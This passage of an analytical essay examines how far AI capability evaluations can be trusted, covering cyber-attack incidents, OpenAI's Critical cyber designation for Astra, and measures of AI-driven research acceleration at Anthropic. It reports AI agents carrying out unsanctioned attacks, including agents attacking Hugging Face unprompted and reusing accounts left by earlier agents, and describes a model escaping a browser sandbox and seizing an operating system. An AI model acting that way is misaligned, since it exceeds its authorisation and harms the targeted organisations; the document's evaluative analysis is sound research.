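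The targets aren't a random sample either. Spies choose organisations that have something they want, and criminals often choose ones that look easy to attack. The agents in the Hugging Face attack targeted a company connected with their evaluation. We therefore can't infer much from these cases about the chance of breaking into, for example, a typical hospital.

The amount of help also varies. People directed Claude in the spying campaign. The agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face without being told to, but they had one another's help. If evaluators added up the successes, they would combine the abilities of a model, a skilled team using a model, and hundreds of agents working together.

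Unlike most people who report incidents, UK AISI knew the total number of runs. Its figures imply that 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) included unsanctioned actions. However, the runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Misconfigurations also made some tasks look impossible to solve within the rules. The 21% applies to that week of testing, and another institute shouldn't expect to get the same figure.

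Evaluators can get a more useful rate by turning an incident into a test. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved and added tempting but off-limits targets. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol went for them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But in UK AISI's simulations of software supply-chain attacks, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results may be correct for their own scenarios. But they measure what a model is inclined to do, and a model that never attacks unprompted may still be very good at attacking when asked.

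### The evidence for OpenAI's Critical designation

In early August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold for such capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra did meet it.

A model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Most of OpenAI's published evidence concerns the first condition.

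| Evidence | Result | What a second team would need |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Full marks | The public benchmark, and Astra with relaxed cyber safeguards |
| OpenAI's set of 20 V8 flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 | Far more working exploits than GPT-5.6 Sol, and two previously unknown flaws | Relaxed safeguards, and OpenAI's set or a new one built from the same disclosures |
| Long attacks on a browser and an operating system | Working exploits for both | Relaxed safeguards, the names and configurations of the products, and experts to supervise |
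| Irregular's challenges on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 solved, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Relaxed safeguards and Irregular's challenges |

All four require a version of Astra that most people can't use. With standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. Repeating ExploitBench on the ordinary product would therefore mostly test the safeguards.

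OpenAI doubts the ExploitBench result because Astra may have learned about the flaws in training, so it built the set of 20 newer flaws. These became public after the model's knowledge cutoff, so memory can't explain its success on them. Astra also solved 99.2% of the challenges on SRE-Bench at least once in four attempts. That benchmark uses 19 privately written programs to test whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. Contamination therefore doesn't account for Astra's strength, although neither test requires the model to find an unknown flaw in a hardened system.

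The attacks on the browser and the operating system come closest to meeting the definition. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the goal, the source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

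This is impressive, and much more direct than a benchmark score. But OpenAI says its experts supervised "several" such evaluations and describes the outcome of only two, so readers can't tell how often Astra succeeded. Success against two targets out of two would be strong evidence, but success against two out of ten would make "many hardened systems" look like an exaggeration.

OpenAI's accounts of the operating system attack also differ. On 1 September it said that Astra had combined multiple flaws to gain control. Two days later, it wrote in the system card that Astra had found several flaws and used one of them to complete the exploit. The difference may just be loose wording, but it matters for judging the model's skill because an exploit that needs several flaws is usually harder to build.

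Irregular's results make the evidence less clear. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, and it beat GPT-5.6 Sol by far more than chance could explain. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. Seven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%, so they don't contradict OpenAI's results. Irregular also tested without public internet access, and it may have used fewer helper agents or a stricter definition of "fully hardened".

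There is good evidence that Astra can attack some hardened products by itself, but weaker evidence that it can attack many. This is enough for the decision OpenAI had to make, since OpenAI had already been unable to rule out the capability, but it doesn't establish how much of the world's important software Astra could break into.

Outsiders can still check part of the claim later. OpenAI has withheld the product names because the flaws may not be fixed yet, but it reported the flaws to the companies and volunteers who maintain the software. These maintainers can check whether the flaws are real and how serious they are. OpenAI would have to show somebody the full logs of every attempt to confirm that Astra found the flaws without help, and to establish how many other products it attacked without success.

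## AI research: set tasks against the speed of actual development

Developers also test whether a model could automate AI research or greatly speed it up, because stronger models might then arrive faster than anyone could test them or build safeguards. A model may double what researchers get done even if it can't replace them. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

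Unlike biological attacks, AI research happens every day at AI companies, with the same models they test, so they can compare a model's score with what happened in their own research. Anthropic has published a lot of material for such a comparison.

### A 52-fold speed-up on one task

Anthropic gives each new model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

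The pace of Anthropic's own development rose far less. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of an August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true factor could plausibly be above 2. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained, AI-driven doubling of the pace of development. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5 times.

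The newest estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the heavily redacted report from November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR thought the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

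Taking 80% of the increase gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.8 times, or 1.2 to 2.6 across METR's range. This range is compatible both with Anthropic's September finding and with AI having already more than doubled the pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR calculated from figures in the private August report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a company that reports only which side of the threshold it is on leaves out the most useful information.

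The 52-fold and twofold figures measure different things. The 52-fold figure is how much faster one program runs, which depends on how slow it was to begin with. Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training, and its own training code presumably leaves much less room for improvement. The twofold figure is about how quickly new models get better. A company that saw only the 52-fold figure might expect research to have changed far more than it has.

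### Work that the model doesn't speed up

One likely reason for the gap is that much of the work lies outside tasks like this one. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, from computing. If a model does half of the company's work (f = 0.5) 52 times faster (s = 52), the overall speed-up is 1.96. A later model that did the same half 500 times faster would raise it only to about 2.0, so the task score could keep rising with almost no effect on the company's overall speed. If f were 0.9, a 52-fold speed-up would make the company 8.5 times faster. The task measures s but not f.

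Anthropic has run into such limits. Its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and staff have more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge it.

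### Passing the tests and being usable

The training-code task is also easy to score, since a program can time the code and check its output. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers can train models on any task specified precisely enough to be a benchmark. Scores on such tasks may therefore rise faster than ability on work that can't be specified as precisely.

A change to a program can pass every test and still be unfit to merge, for example because it duplicates existing code or nobody else can follow it. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified scores only whether the tests pass. Kapoor and colleagues cite audits of whether a project's maintainers would accept the models' solutions. They consider these audits a partial remedy for the benchmark's weak validity, though the audits don't show the most a model could do.

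Repairing such code can use up much of the time saved. For example, if a model takes ten minutes to write a change that would take an engineer four hours, the writing is 24 times faster. If the engineer then spends an hour checking and repairing the code, the whole task is 3.4 times faster.

Anthropic reports both a count of the code its engineers merge and staff opinions of that code. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It relies on staff opinion to judge whether other engineers can understand and build on the code. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though they didn't all agree.

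Models can also do well on a research problem if it comes with a score. In April, Anthropic described an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

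### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on problems with no such number to raise. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tables of data have changed too much for a model to handle. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

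The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty machines and wrote two complete papers. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The authors found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents had dropped these hypotheses after small, weak experiments and then written up negative results. In the study on tables, the agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

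Automatic reviews could only partly replace the authors' judgement. The agents could consult a reviewing agent and several outside AI tools. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the authors. But it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers the authors thought were clearly bad, and it listed fatal flaws alongside trivial ones. The most lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers can recognise a good one.

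Two rejections out of two are compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 78%, so the study gives little evidence of how often agents fail. Its description of how they failed is more informative. Both agents stopped with over half their budget for model use unspent, and neither started over when the reviews stayed negative. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding software. That agent also ran weak experiments and reported a negative result, although it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

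The researchers who judged the papers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Blind reviewers would avoid this bias, but their verdicts are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer could also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues disclose, as a possible bias, that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They collected predictions from twelve collaborators beforehand. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would get at least a weak accept, and nearly all who answered expected, wrongly, that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited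 that model's abilities in AI research.

One of the papers has since been published and a later model could find the answer online, so another team would have to repeat the method with new unpublished papers. The original team has released the reviews and some of the logs, so outsiders can check its explanation of what went wrong.

The study supports the explanation that models do much better when a task has a score, but it doesn't rule out a large speed-up in AI development. METR found that Anthropic's staff used AI mostly as an assistant, and a person who chooses the question and notices dead ends supplies much of what the agents in the study lacked. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research.

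### How fast development is going

The estimate of a doubling in actual development speed is also limited by its reliance on benchmarks. METR based it largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warns that the gain may be smaller on messy tasks that are hard to grade. If models improve faster on tasks that are easy to grade than on others, both the 52 and the 1.9 will be too high as measures of research ability.

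The result also depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a small news site, reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent growth look faster. Outsiders can't easily check this because most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are internal, according to *Epoch AI*, hugobowne's notes on the company's tests.

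Public data can support part of the finding. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. People could have invented those without help from AI, so a faster trend alone doesn't show what caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but its 80% figure for AI being the cause is a guess.

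A randomised trial would normally establish the cause. METR ran one in which experienced programmers worked with or without early-2025 models, and the models slowed them down. By February 2026, METR considered the design unreliable (METR, 2026). Some programmers refused to take part or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. If AI tripled the speed of half of all tasks and did nothing for the rest, and programmers withheld the tasks it sped up, the trial would show no effect. Many programmers now also run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any single task hard to measure.

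### Asking the staff, and asking Claude

Without a trial, companies rely on staff to estimate their own productivity gains. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic researchers gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would without AI. In informal polls in October, staff using the strongest internal model estimated a gain of around 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence. A 12-fold gain across a company would be hard to reconcile with a pace of development that has only doubled, unless something else were holding it back.

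People may also answer a different question from the one the company cares about. In a report on its own survey, METR (2026) explains that staff who use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped can overstate its value when they estimate their speed. In a possible example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors in April, which an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on them, so Anthropic didn't save four years of planned work.

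Surveys can also fail in simpler ways. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said the report's evidence alone would probably not have convinced it that the risk from automated research was very low, although later evidence helped.

In September, Anthropic introduced a measure that relies less on opinion. Its R&D Automation Index rates pieces of work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without a human. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the work had reached AL5. The company used its own models to rate the work and drew on internal records, including Slack messages, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*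 explains.

This measure is much closer to actual AI development than the training-code task is, but the share of work Claude leads doesn't directly measure the speed-up. If that 26% had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of 1.35 times. The real speed-up could be smaller if those tasks were quick to begin with, or larger if Claude also speeds up the work it doesn't lead. The Claude model rating the work may also be too generous to Claude, or may rate the written record of a task without seeing how much a person did in conversation.

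Another of Anthropic's measures shows how much the choice of cases matters. The company found 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, and asked models what to do next. In 64% of these cases, a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic disclosed both results and says the first isn't a like-for-like comparison. A reader who saw only the 64% could conclude that the model had better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

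OpenAI's claims are no easier to check. Kirgis and colleagues cite OpenAI's July statement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, and note that this does not appear in the 81-page system card. Success on a company's own research is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, but outsiders can't repeat it without the code, the computing power and the staff who judged the result.

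### Data that would allow a check

Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar measurements. If more companies published totals, readers could follow trends more easily, but they would need the underlying records to check those totals.

| Measure | What the company could share | What others could then do |
|---|---|---|
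| Training-code task | Starting code, correctness checks, hardware, budget and every attempt | Re-run it on public models and look for shortcuts |
| Share of work that AI leads | A random sample of work records, with the ratings and rules | Rate the same records without seeing Claude's ratings |
| Pace of improvement | Dated scores for every model, including unreleased ones, and the analysis code | Re-analyse the trend and drop suspect benchmarks |
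| Effect of AI on the pace | Results from projects that got a new model at different, randomly chosen times | Separate the model's effect from other changes |

The second row doesn't need a large sample. With 400 records, outside raters could estimate a share of 26% to within about 4 percentage points. Embedded evaluators could do this without taking the records out of the building. To show the pace of improvement, a company could publish old scores after a year or two, when they would be less useful to competitors.

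The last row matters most for validation. Scores on the training-code task and the pace of development both rose over the past year, but so did the number of agents and much else, so a correlation between them would prove little. If a company gave a new model to half its projects a month before the others, it could compare how far each half got towards goals that managers had set beforehand. Assigning the model by project would also keep programmers from withholding the tasks where AI helps most. The company would lose a month of the model's help on half its projects, and the two halves would have to share as little code as possible to keep the model's help from spreading to both.
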